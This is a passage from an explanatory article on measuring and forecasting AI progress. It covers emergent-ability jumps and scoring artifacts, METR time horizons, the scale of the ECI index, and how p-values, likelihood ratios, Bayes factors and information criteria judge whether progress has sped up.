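The researchers then deliberately created jumps in vision networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs improved smoothly with size when scored by their average error. The same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when scored by the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff. The researchers got the same effect with handwritten digits by giving credit only if a network read every digit in a set correctly.

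These experiments prove that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that it produced any particular one. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't claim that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. They add that with some 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and ten families of AI models to search through, a few combinations might show a jump by chance.

Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argues that these abilities are notable because scaling curves from smaller AI models don't easily predict them, and because nobody specifies them in training. He also argues that in arithmetic the exact answer is what matters. Niroula recounts that argument in an essay and thinks it applies widely, since most of the problems people care about, such as radiological diagnosis and weather forecasting, depend non-linearly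 on the error per token. If a job needs ten correct steps and nobody checks them, the customer experiences the rise from 0.11 to 0.60, even if the underlying improvement was smooth.

### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Wei's reply leaves open whether the ability behind the score also jumps, but some later experiments suggest that it can. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on certain tasks performance rises sharply only once training loss falls below a threshold, whether or not the score is continuous.

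Most charts of this kind show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small AI models on addition with 200 random seeds at each size. A seed fixes the random parts of training, such as the starting values and the order of the data. The training problems had up to 35 digits, and the test problems had 40. At many sizes the runs split into two clusters, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. Accuracy rose smoothly with model size for some seeds and jumped for others.

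Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 0%, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises evenly, from 9% to 81% in steps of 18 points. But a developer who trains one AI model at each size sees only scores of 0% or 90%, and chance determines where the score jumps. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in real runs. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually. The one abrupt change in the distribution came at a minimum size, such as three layers, below which no run succeeded.

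The researchers checked whether the clusters came from exact-match scoring by switching to a continuous score, the loss on the worst token of each answer, and the clusters remained. They also reset the last layers of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 80 random seeds and retrained it on news text mixed with 10% questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. Some runs stayed near 0% accuracy because they never learned the answer format, while the others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The loss on the exam questions also formed more than one cluster, whereas the loss on the training data formed only one. Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so the evidence comes from small networks and partly reset ones.

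Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the AI model. They used the Pythia language models, whose developers saved copies throughout training, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to notice that a sequence is repeating and continue it. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved copies. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that this probability changes smoothly, but they considered how it changes with model size, whereas Baherwani and colleagues considered how it changes during training.

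At the same moment, the AI model's attention changed. Attention determines which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. Before the jump it was spread almost evenly, and afterwards certain parts of the model attended to the previous token and to the token worth copying. When Baherwani and colleagues put the later attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared there too. At the two largest sizes all ten seeds learned the task, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The main results come from single prompts. For most of training the saved copies are also 1,000 steps apart, so a quick but continuous rise would look the same as an instant one.

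Both camps were partly right about small AI models, because exact scoring exaggerates many jumps but some specific skills do appear abruptly. An average over hundreds of tasks stays smooth if the skills behind it appear at different times. It jumps only if many skills appear together, or if one skill that many of the tasks depend on appears abruptly.

### What a tenfold rise in the time horizon is worth

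METR's tasks are also mostly scored as pass or fail, but the time horizon is a task length rather than a score, so this scoring affects it differently. If an AI model completes each step correctly with a constant probability p, its chance of completing the whole task falls to 50% at L = log 0.5 / log p steps. That is 13.5 steps with 95% accuracy per step and 27.4 with 97.5%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. If the error rate halved every six months, the time horizon would follow a straight line on METR's log chart, while accuracy per step would seem to level off just below 100%.

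METR's logistic curve doesn't assume a constant error rate. It assumes that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian relax that assumption. In the simpler of their two statistical models, the probability p that AI model j succeeds at a task of t minutes satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = αⱼ − β · f(log₂ t)

Here αⱼ is the AI model's ability, β is a steepness shared by all AI models, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. In METR's version, f is effectively a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian use a spline, a smooth curve built from short pieces, and require only that it never falls. Their fuller statistical model also gives each task its own difficulty and accounts for related tasks and for repeated runs that tend to agree. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about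 60% if the runs were independent.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. If f were straight throughout and β were 0.6, making tasks ten times as long would lower log(p / (1 − p)) by 2.0, so an AI model that solves half of all three-minute tasks would solve 12% of half-hour tasks. But if difficulty rises by only 0.5 units between 3 and 30 minutes, a value chosen for illustration, the drop is 0.3 and the same AI model solves 43% of half-hour tasks. A gain in ability of 0.3 on this scale would then raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours would take a gain of 2.0, nearly seven times as much.

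On a flat stretch like this, an AI model's true time horizon can rise sharply while its ability improves slowly. If ability grew by 1.0 a year, the first tenfold rise in time horizon would take under four months and the second would take two years.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the splines much as METR had tested its curves. They left out a fifth of the task families at a time, fitted the splines to the rest, and predicted the results on the families left out. They measured accuracy in 12 ways, combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Two of the rules score the predicted probabilities, and two score the 50% and 80% time horizons. Both versions of the spline predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models lie outside METR's published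 95% intervals. For most individual AI models, the advantage is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for the splines comes from the pooled results.

Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth of time horizons as an empirical finding, and their fits don't use release dates. They also assume that METR's tasks represent real software work and that the human times are sound.

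The correction also has little effect on the newest AI models, for which the old and new curves nearly coincide. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities αⱼ and plotted them instead of time horizons, the result was almost identical to METR's published series (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability on its tasks than of time horizons in the strict sense, and switching to the ability scale would probably not remove a recent bend in METR's trend.

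Longer tasks could bring the problem back. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in step with the logarithm of human time beyond METR's current range, which ends at about 30 hours. If difficulty levelled off again between, say, one and two weeks, an AI model that reached that range would show a very large rise in its time horizon from a modest gain in ability. METR's November 2026 update, with its much longer tasks, makes this a practical concern.

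### An index without a natural unit

A time horizon is at least measured in minutes, but the ECI has no such unit, which Nguyen and Fithian describe as a drawback of combining many benchmarks in one index. The ECI formula's expected score depends only on *a* · (C − D), the benchmark's slope times the gap between the AI model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The predicted scores stay the same if we add 100 to every C and D, or if we double every C and D and halve every *a*. The zero and the size of a point are therefore conventions, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

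This does not affect a claim that progress has sped up, because the ratio of the new slope to the old one is the same in any such units. The shape of the S-curve matters more. Suppose three AI models, released a year apart, score 20%, 50% and 80% on a benchmark. At least three S-curves fit these scores exactly, but they imply different trends. With the logistic curve, the two gaps in capability are 1.39 units each, so progress looks steady. With the lopsided S-curve 1 − exp(−exp(x)), the gaps are 1.13 and 0.84, so progress seems to have slowed by a quarter. With that curve's mirror image, the gaps swap places, so progress seems to have sped up by a third.

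Results on many overlapping benchmarks narrow the choice of scale if the curve relating ability to score must have the same shape for every benchmark. But it isn't obvious why a chess puzzle test and a programming test should share a shape. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, the data determine only how the AI models rank, not how far apart they are. A second index that shows the same bend is some evidence that the bend is real, unless both indices share the same artefact.

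Defenders of such an index can reply that a forecast on a fixed scale is still testable. Suppose an AI model with C = 0 scores 27% on a benchmark with D = 1 and a = 1. One forecaster expects C to keep rising by one unit a year, and another expects it to rise by two. They therefore predict that next year's AI model will score 50% and 73% on this benchmark, respectively, and testing that model will show which forecast was closer. Relabelling the units would not change either percentage.

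This test works only if the forecasters fix the shape of the curve and the benchmark values before the new results come in. Otherwise, Epoch AI's joint estimate can change the scores of old AI models whenever it adds new benchmarks. The reply defends predictions about the index and benchmark scores, but it can't show that index points measure amounts of capability. METR's finding that Anthropic's own index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 applies to that index, and another reasonable scale could give a different factor.

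### Checking a jump against the scale

A good first check is to redraw the chart on a second scale that makes sense for the measure. In METR's January 2026 data, the time horizon rose by 61 minutes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 and by 106 minutes from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5. In doublings, those rises are 1.01 and 0.58, so which jump was larger depends on the axis. A smooth change of scale can bend a straight line but cannot put a sharp corner in it, although a bend and a corner look alike when the points are few and noisy.

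Comparing AI models that reached the same level at different times helps show whether the scale caused a jump. A bend caused by the scale appears at a particular range of scores, such as 2 to 30 minutes, so developers a year behind the frontier should show the same bend a year later. If frontier and lagging developers all speed up in the same month, the scale is an unlikely cause.

An evaluator can then replace the pass-or-fail score with a continuous one, such as the share of steps completed, the number of errors, or the probability the AI model gave to the right answer, depending on what they have recorded. If they have only passes and failures, they can run more attempts instead. An evaluator needs about 300 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from an AI model that succeeds 1% of the time. If the jump remains under a continuous score, the next check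 is a second training run, though nobody outside the company is likely to get one for a frontier AI model.

Finally, whether a jump is real depends on whether the claim is about the score or the ability behind it. Someone who wants to know whether an AI model can finish a ten-step job without supervision should use the exact-match score, and for that purpose a jump from 0.11 to 0.60 is real. Someone who claims that AI research has sped up needs the accuracy per step, which rose at a constant pace in the table. A forecaster can use both measures by extending the trend in accuracy per step and then converting the result to an exact-match score. After accuracies of 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, the next three should be 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. Raising these to the tenth power gives 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, the scores that the straight line through the exact-match scores missed. The method fails when the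 errors are far from independent, or when the accuracy per step also jumps suddenly, as it did in the Pythia models.

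## Significance tests and likelihood ratios on the same data

METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in 273 days. To judge whether progress has sped up, a forecaster can test whether that rise is compatible with the old, slow trend, or compare several trends to see which predicted it best. The two methods can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

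### One rise and three trends

The rise is log₂(320/60) = 2.415 doublings. A trend with a doubling time of T days predicts 273/T doublings over the same period. METR's fit to the full series (196.5 days) predicts 1.39 doublings, its fit since 2023 (130.8 days) predicts 2.09, and its fit since 2024 (88.6 days) predicts 3.08.

The standard errors of the two time horizons are 0.44 and 0.54 doublings, so the rise has a standard error of 0.70 if the errors are independent. Assume also that the error follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The distance between the observed rise and a prediction, in standard errors, is then

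z = (observed rise − predicted rise) / standard error

For the slow trend, z is (2.415 − 1.389) / 0.70 = 1.47. A normal variable falls at least 1.47 standard deviations from its mean, in either direction, 14% of the time, so the two-sided p-value is 0.14. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the forecaster does not reject the slow trend.

To get a likelihood ratio, the forecaster calculates the height of each trend's bell curve at the observed rise, which is exp(−z²/2) / (0.70 · √(2π)). The denominator is the same for every trend and cancels, leaving

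likelihood ratio = exp((z₀² − z₁²) / 2)

where z₀ belongs to the slow trend and z₁ to its rival. For the 130.8-day trend, that is exp((1.47² − 0.47²) / 2), or about 2.6.

| Doubling time (days) | Predicted rise (doublings) | z | Two-sided p-value | Probability density | Likelihood ratio over the slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 | 1.39 | 1.47 | 0.14 | 0.195 | 1 |
| 130.8 | 2.09 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.511 | 2.6 |
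| 88.6 | 3.08 | −0.95 | 0.34 | 0.362 | 1.9 |

The test rejects none of the three trends. The likelihood ratios rank them, with the middle one first, but the differences are small.

Both results depend on the assumed error. If the errors of the two AI models have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the rise falls to about 0.5 doublings. The p-value for the slow trend drops to 0.04, which counts as significant, and the likelihood ratios rise to 6.6 and 3.4. A forecaster who reports only "significant" or "not significant" would reverse the conclusion because of a correlation nobody has measured precisely.

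The comparison is also unfair because METR fitted all three trends to data that include these two AI models. The trends fitted to data since 2023 and since 2024 use fewer other points, so the two models affected those trends more. The example shows how the methods work, but a proper test would fix the three doubling times now and compare their predictions for AI models released later.

### Why the rival has to make a prediction

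Suppose the rise had been 2.79 doublings, two standard errors above the slow trend's prediction. The p-value would be 0.046, and the forecaster would reject the slow trend at the 5% level. Now suppose the rival hypothesis is that AI progress has exploded, with a doubling time of 56 days. It predicts 4.89 doublings, five standard errors above the slow trend's prediction, so the observed rise falls three standard errors short of it. The likelihood ratio is exp((3² − 2²) / 2), or about 12, in favour of the slow trend.

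In this case, the explosion fits the data even worse than the slow trend, which also fits badly. In *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016), the statistician Andrew Gelman criticises researchers who reject a straw-man null hypothesis and take this as evidence for the alternative they prefer. He doesn't think switching methods would solve the problem, since researchers can also use confidence intervals and Bayesian methods to make weak evidence look strong.

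A rival that predicted exactly 2.79 doublings would do best. Its likelihood ratio over the slow trend would be exp(2²/2), or 7.4, the highest possible for any rival with the same error. Each p-value in this example therefore sets a maximum likelihood ratio: 6.8 for a p-value of 0.05, 28 for 0.01 and 224 for 0.001. A result that just reaches significance at the 0.05 level is at most seven times as probable under a rival as under the null hypothesis.

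### The law of likelihood

Using such ratios to measure evidence goes back to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who stated the law of likelihood in 1965. Under this law, if hypothesis A makes the observed data more probable than hypothesis B does, the data are evidence for A over B, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of that evidence. *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* (2015) traces a separate school of statistics to Hacking's book and A.W.F. Edwards's 1972 book on likelihood.

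In 1997, the statistician Richard Royall called a likelihood ratio above 8 fairly strong evidence and one above 32 strong evidence, as Zhang (2009) recounts in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*. *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors* (Dudbridge, 2022) describes the thought experiment behind these numbers. Someone draws balls from an urn, putting each one back, to find out whether all the balls are black or only half of them. Each black ball doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of "all black", so three in a row give 8 and five give 32. The ratio of 2.6 for the 130.8-day trend falls between the ratios for one black ball (2) and two (4).

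Royall's school separates three questions that forecasters easily confuse: what the data show, what to believe and what to do. The likelihood ratio addresses only the first, and only for a stated pair of hypotheses. The blog post *Understanding Bayes: A Look at the Likelihood* gives an example with 300 heads in 500 coin flips. This result favours a fair coin over one that lands heads 75% of the time by nearly 24 million to one. But it also favours a coin that lands heads 60% of the time over the fair coin, by nearly 24,000 to one.

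### The proposal to report likelihoods

In *Likelihood functions, p-values, and the replication crisis*, Yudkowsky uses an invented debate between a Bayesian and a scientist to argue that journals should replace p-values with likelihoods. The Bayesian wants papers to include their raw data and some likelihoods, so that readers can calculate the likelihood of any other hypothesis. The null hypothesis then has no special status, so an experiment that favours it doesn't count as a failure.

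For the time horizon, a paper could include the likelihood of every doubling time. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* describes a compact summary called the 1/k support interval, which contains every value whose likelihood is at least 1/k of the best-fitting value's. With a standard error of 0.70, the best-fitting doubling time is 113 days and the 1/8 support interval runs from 71 to 276 days. The doubling times of all three of METR's trends lie inside it, as do many that nobody has proposed.

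Likelihood ratios from independent experiments are also easy to combine, because they can be multiplied. Ratios of 4 and 9 for the same pair of hypotheses give 36, whereas the product of two p-values is not a valid p-value. On a chart of AI progress, though, successive rises are not independent. If METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is too high, the measured rise up to it is too large and the next one will probably be too small. The forecaster therefore has to calculate the likelihood of the whole series at once.

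Another argument for the change is that significance tests can give inconsistent results. The blog post *The One-Sided P-Value Paradox* uses an example from Royall that also applies to the time horizon. With a standard error of 0.60, the one-sided p-value for the slow trend would be 0.044 and the two-sided one 0.087. At the 0.05 level, the forecaster could then claim that progress is faster than the slow trend but not that it is different. Unlike likelihood ratios, p-values also depend on when the researcher planned to stop collecting data.

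The scientist in Yudkowsky's dialogue doubts that one tool suits every purpose and expects the new system to have its own problems. Yudkowsky warns that this character may not represent the opposing view well, and that it has better arguments than these.

### What error rates add

A defender of significance tests can answer that the two p-values in the paradox belong to different tests, and that the researcher should have chosen one test beforehand. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson treated a test as a rule for making decisions and judged it by how often it leads to mistakes. In their approach, the researcher fixes the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, usually at 5%, and then looks for the test with the most power.

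*Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* (Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues, 2019) describes how close Neyman-Pearson testing is to Royall's method. Neyman and Pearson proved that when both hypotheses are fully specified, no test with the same false alarm rate has more power than one based on the likelihood ratio. The two methods differ in the threshold they apply to that ratio. Royall uses 8 or 32 whatever the sample size, whereas Neyman and Pearson adjust the threshold to keep the false alarm rate fixed.

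A fixed false alarm rate is useful to anyone who has to act on many charts. If a government office tightened its rules whenever a trend appeared to break, it would want to know how often it would do so when the trend had not broken. Neyman and Pearson also required that the null hypothesis be chosen so that wrongly rejecting it is the more serious mistake, as when a court presumes innocence. The usual null is that the old trend continues, which implies that a false alarm is worse than a missed speed-up. Someone responsible for safety measures might reasonably think the missed speed-up is worse.

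Likelihood ratios also offer some protection against error. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the ratio in favour of a rival hypothesis ever reaches 8 is at most one in eight, even if someone checks it after every observation. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) credits this result to Herbert Robbins. The limit holds only if the rival is chosen in advance and the measurement error is described correctly. The false alarm rate of a significance test also depends on a correct description of the measurement error.

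Significance tests have a clearer advantage when nobody has a good alternative hypothesis. Suppose the time horizon had risen by six doublings in the 273 days, from one hour to 64. The likelihood ratio would favour the 130.8-day trend over the slow one by more than 400 to 1. But the p-value would be about 2 in 100 million for the 130.8-day trend, and 3 in 100,000 even for the 88.6-day trend. Either all three trends or the error bars would then almost certainly be wrong. The likelihood ratios would not show this, because they only compare the trends with each other. R.A. Fisher, who popularised the p-value, used it in roughly this way, to check whether a single hypothesis described the data adequately.

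The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed the idea of error control into an account of evidence called severe testing. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well had the claim been false. Spanos (2024), in *How the Post-Data Severity Converts Testing Results into Evidence*, applies this to 9,869 births in Cyprus in 1995, of which 52.2% were boys. A test rejects the null hypothesis that the true share is 50% or less, with a p-value of 0.000006. The claim that the true share is above 51.6% passes with a severity of 0.9, but the claim that it is above 52.2% reaches only 0.5. Severity therefore shows how large a departure from the null hypothesis the data support, which the p-value alone does not.

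For the time horizon, the severity of the claim that the true rise exceeds *m* doublings is the probability of observing a rise of 2.415 doublings or less if the true rise is exactly *m*. The claim that the doubling time was shorter than 196.5 days has a severity of 0.93, compared with 0.68 for 130.8 days and 0.17 for 88.6 days. A forecaster who requires a severity of at least 0.9 could claim only that the doubling time was below about 180 days.

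Dennis and colleagues object that severity requires an extra calculation for each claim and doesn't yet handle comparisons among many hypotheses, or between hypotheses of different forms. This makes it less useful for deciding whether a trend has a corner, a step or a curve. But it suits disputes over the size of a speed-up, because the forecaster must state how large a speed-up the evidence supports.

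### Why "not significant" does not mean "no change"

The p-value of 0.14 does not rule out a speed-up, because the test could easily miss a real one. Suppose the doubling time had fallen to 130.8 days, making the true rise 2.09 doublings. To reject the slow trend at the 5% level, the forecaster needs an observed rise above 1.39 + 1.96 × 0.70, or 2.76 doublings. Given the measurement error, the observed rise would exceed that threshold only 17% of the time (the test's power). If the doubling time had fallen to 88.6 days, the power would be 68%.

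Researchers often aim for a power of 80%. With the same error at each end, two measurements would need to be about 770 days apart to reach that power for the change to 130.8 days, and about 320 days apart for the change to 88.6 days. Measuring AI models released in between would shorten the time needed, but would shorten it less if those measurements share errors.

Likelihood ratios can show that there is too little data to distinguish two trends, but they can't make up for the shortage. If the 130.8-day trend is true, a single rise like this has only a 6% chance of favouring it over the slow trend by at least 8 to 1. In nearly all other cases the ratio falls between 1/8 and 8, which Royall calls weak evidence. The forecaster could have calculated beforehand that this comparison probably wouldn't give strong evidence for either trend.

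Results that are not significant individually can together be evidence of an effect. When METR changed its testing software from Vivaria to Inspect, it compared the scores of five AI models task by task. Only three tasks showed a significant difference, but 51 had higher scores with Vivaria and 31 with Inspect. If the software made no difference and the tasks were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 4% of the time. METR thinks the pattern is probably due to two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, which did significantly better with Vivaria overall.

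Showing that a trend has not changed requires a different test. In equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to check that a generic drug works like the original, the researcher first states how large a difference would matter. The null hypothesis is that the difference is at least that large, and the researcher has to reject it in both directions. With a standard error of 0.70, a forecaster can't pass such a test at the 5% level for any margin below 1.15 doublings. Even if the observed rise had matched the slow trend exactly, the data would have ruled out only doubling times that were shorter than about 107 days or implausibly long.

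A likelihood ratio can support the null hypothesis directly, though again only against a specific alternative. Suppose the rise had been 1.0 doubling. The data would then favour the slow trend over the 88.6-day trend by 71 to 1, which is strong evidence against a large speed-up, but over the 130.8-day trend by only 2.9 to 1. The p-value for the slow trend would be 0.58 whichever alternative was considered, so it would not show this difference.

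### When the rival is only "progress is faster"

Many claims about AI progress don't include a specific rate. "Progress is faster" could mean a doubling time of 190 days or 20 days, and the same rise has a different probability under each. The law of likelihood doesn't apply to such a claim until someone decides how to combine these probabilities.

Zhang proposes using the best-fitting value on each side. In one of his examples, taken from Royall, 9 of 17 patients responded to a new treatment, while the standard treatment works for about 20%. The best-fitting success rate above 20% is 9/17, or 53%, and the data are 91 times as probable at that rate as at 20%. Zhang counts this as strong evidence that the new treatment is better. In the time-horizon example, the best-fitting faster trend is the 113-day one, and the data are 2.9 times as probable under it as under the slow trend.

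The drawback of maximising is that a vague hypothesis is judged by whichever of its predictions fits best once the result is known. A hypothesis that allows any doubling time therefore never does worse than one that specifies a single doubling time, even when that doubling time is the true one. Zhang acknowledges that under his rule the data usually cannot support a single value over all the others.

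With several free parameters, the distortion can be large. In *p‐Values Are Not Evidence*, Arno, Blackmore and colleagues (2026) calculated likelihood ratios for 855 published tests in ecology and related fields. Fifteen tests had a p-value below 0.05 but a ratio under 10. This is unsurprising, because a p-value just below 0.05 corresponds to a maximised ratio of about 7 with one free parameter. Ten tests had a p-value above 0.05 but a ratio over 100, and Arno and colleagues treat these as cases where a significance test would miss strong evidence.

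A more mundane explanation is that nine of the ten came from F-tests, which often test several parameters at once. One of the paper's examples, a study of wild, farmed and hybrid salmon, has a p-value of 0.38 and a ratio of 25 for the idea that the site affected how well some types of fish did more than others. With four types of fish at three sites, that idea adds six parameters. Even if there were no such difference, fitting six parameters to noise would produce a ratio of 14 or more about half the time, and 25 or more about 38% of the time. Unlike the raw ratio, the p-value accounts for the extra parameters. Criteria such as BIC correct for them by applying a penalty for each parameter.

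Alternatively, the forecaster can give each possible value a weight before seeing the data, then take the weighted average of the likelihoods. The weights are called a prior distribution, and the average divided by the likelihood of the null hypothesis is called a Bayes factor. If every success rate between 20% and 100% gets equal weight, the Bayes factor for the new treatment is 33 instead of 91, because the result was unlikely under many of those rates.

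The drawback is that the Bayes factor depends on the weights given to the predicted rises. The table shows the Bayes factor for "progress is faster" over the slow trend when every predicted rise from 1.39 doublings up to a given maximum has equal weight.

| Largest rise allowed (doublings in 273 days) | Shortest doubling time (days) | Bayes factor over the slow trend |
|---|---|---|
| 3.08 | 88.6 | 2.3 |
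| 5 | 55 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 27 | 0.55 |

In the last row the data favour the slow trend by 1.8 to 1, because most of the weight is on speed-ups that didn't happen. A forecaster who wants credit for predicting a speed-up has to say roughly how large it will be. Otherwise, other people can choose the range and get a different answer. The most useful report would give the result for several ranges, along with the likelihood of each rate so that readers can apply their own weights.

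### Lindley's paradox

A Bayes factor and a significance test can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. In Lindley's paradox, the test rejects the null hypothesis while the Bayes factor supports it, and the conflict grows as the data become more precise.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that AI models still follow the 196.5-day trend, or 1.86 doublings a year. Under the rival, the pace differs from that by an unknown amount, with a normal prior centred on zero and a standard deviation τ of one doubling a year. If the estimated difference has standard error *s* and lies z standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor for the null hypothesis is

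√(1 + τ²/s²) · exp(−(z²/2) · τ² / (τ² + s²))

Each row of the table has z = 2 and therefore the same p-value, 0.046.

| Standard error (doublings a year) | Estimated extra pace (doublings a year) | Implied doubling time (days) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 128 | 2.2 for a changed pace |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 177 | 1.4 for the old trend |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 194 | 13.5 for the old trend |

In the last row, the estimate is two standard errors from the old trend. If the old trend still holds, a gap at least that large happens by chance about once in 22 tries. But the old trend predicted a difference near zero, while the rival hypothesis spread its probability over differences a hundred times larger than the standard error, so the estimate is still much closer to the old trend than to the changes the rival made likely.

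Defenders of significance tests can blame the rival's wide prior, since a prior concentrated on tiny changes would have done better. But significance tests have a related problem, which Spanos calls the large *n* problem. With enough data, a test at a fixed threshold rejects the null hypothesis for even a trivial difference. One remedy is to lower the threshold as the sample grows, for example from 5% with 100 observations to 0.5% with 10,000. Spanos considers such rules arbitrary and prefers to report how large a difference passes with high severity. In the last row, that is a speed-up of at least 0.007 doublings a year, which is too small to matter to a forecaster.

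Measurements of AI progress are far too imprecise to produce the extreme version of the paradox. The pace estimated from the rise between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 has a standard error of about 0.9 doublings a year, which is larger than the standard error in the first row. With these data, the more common danger is reading a p-value near 0.05 as strong evidence when the best possible likelihood ratio is only about 7.

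### From a ratio to a belief

Arno and colleagues describe the ratio of 25 in the salmon study as making one hypothesis 25 times more likely than the other. Even without the problem of the extra parameters, that would be a mistake. The ratio covers only the data, and how probable the hypotheses are also depends on what else is known about them. By Bayes' rule,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

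The prior odds are the odds before seeing the data, and the posterior odds are those afterwards. In Yudkowsky's example of the rule, Professor Plum starts out twice as likely as Miss Scarlet to be guilty of a murder. But the victim was poisoned, and Plum would be only a sixth as likely as Scarlet to use poison, so the odds go from 2 to 1 for Plum to 3 to 1 for Scarlet.

Two forecasters can accept the same likelihood ratio and still reach different conclusions. Suppose both agree that either the 196.5-day or the 130.8-day trend is right, and that the likelihood ratio is 2.6 in favor of the faster one. The forecaster who started with even odds now gives the faster trend a probability of 72%. The other thought the slow trend four times as likely, perhaps because it had held for years, and now gives the faster trend 40%. Yudkowsky's Bayesian therefore wants papers to report likelihoods and leave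 the posterior odds to readers, who may know of other evidence.

Adding a hypothesis changes every probability. If a forecaster starts by giving the three trends equal probability, the slow trend ends up with 18%, the 130.8-day trend with 48% and the 88.6-day trend with 34%. These figures also assume that one of the three is right.

Prior odds matter most when someone invents a hypothesis to fit the result. Yudkowsky gives the example of 20 coin flips. The observed sequence is about a million times more likely if someone rigged the coin to produce exactly that sequence than if the coin is fair. But there are about a million possible sequences, each with its own rigged-coin hypothesis, so each of these hypotheses should start with a prior probability at least a million times smaller than the fair coin's. The same caution applies to a forecaster who looks at the two points, calculates a doubling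 time of 113 days and then says that the data favour it.

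## Choosing between curve shapes

The three trends compared so far were all straight lines on a log chart and differed only in slope. Forecasters also disagree about shape. Two forecasters can accept the same measurements and still expect very different AI models in three years if one thinks the line is bending upwards and the other thinks it is about to flatten.

### The shapes in dispute

In these formulas, H is the time horizon, y is its base-2 logarithm (or the ECI score), t is time in years, and the other letters are constants that the forecaster estimates from the data.

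| Shape | Formula | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + b·t | The doubling time stays constant |
| Quadratic | y = a + b·t + c·t² | The pace changes by the same amount every year |
| Power law | y = a + b·(t + t₀)^p | With p between 1 and 2, the pace rises by less each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | y becomes infinite at the date t₀ |
| Sigmoid | H = γ / (1 + exp(−r·(t − t₁))) | The time horizon levels off at γ |
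| Separate lines | y = a₁ + b₁·t and y = a₂ + b₂·t | Reasoning AI models have their own level and pace |

Reasoning AI models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. The first was OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024.

The sigmoid here shows how the time horizon changes over time, unlike METR's logistic curve, which relates success to task length. At the sigmoid's inflection point, t₁, the time horizon is half its ceiling γ and is growing fastest in minutes per day. On a log chart, the sigmoid starts as a straight line, has half its original slope at the inflection point and ends up flat.

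Suppose the time horizon is now 320 minutes and is doubling at a rate of three times a year under every curve shape. The quadratic's rate rises each year by one doubling per year, the power law has p = 1.5 and t₀ = 3, the hyperbola's limit is four years away, and the sigmoid's ceiling is 640 minutes.

| Shape | One year ago | In one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 40 minutes | 43 hours | 2,700 hours |
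| Power law | 48 minutes | 50 hours | 10,700 hours |
| Quadratic | 57 minutes | 60 hours | 62,000 hours |
| Hyperbola | 61 minutes | 85 hours | 42 million years |
| Sigmoid | 10 minutes | 10.5 hours | 10.7 hours |

At the point one year ago, the first four shapes differ by at most 0.6 doublings, about the standard error of one measurement. The sigmoid is easier to distinguish because its past growth must be much faster to match the others' pace today. Separate lines give the same forecast as a straight line fitted only to reasoning AI models.

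### Scores that penalise extra constants

A quadratic with c = 0 is a straight line, so the best-fitting quadratic always fits the past at least as well as the best-fitting line. To compare them fairly, analysts add a penalty for each extra constant. Two common scores are the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and the Akaike information criterion with a correction for small samples (AICc):

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln n

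AICc = n · ln(RSS/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of points, and k is the number of estimated quantities, including the size of the error. RSS is the residual sum of squares, which adds up the squared distances between the points and the curve. Lower scores are better.

Take 12 points and compare a straight line with a curve that has two more constants and half the RSS.

| | Straight line (k = 3) | Richer curve (k = 5) | Change |
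|---|---|---|---|
| Fit term, relative to the line | 0 | −8.3 | −8.3 |
| BIC penalty | 7.5 | 12.4 | +5.0 |
| AICc penalty | 9.0 | 20.0 | +11.0 |

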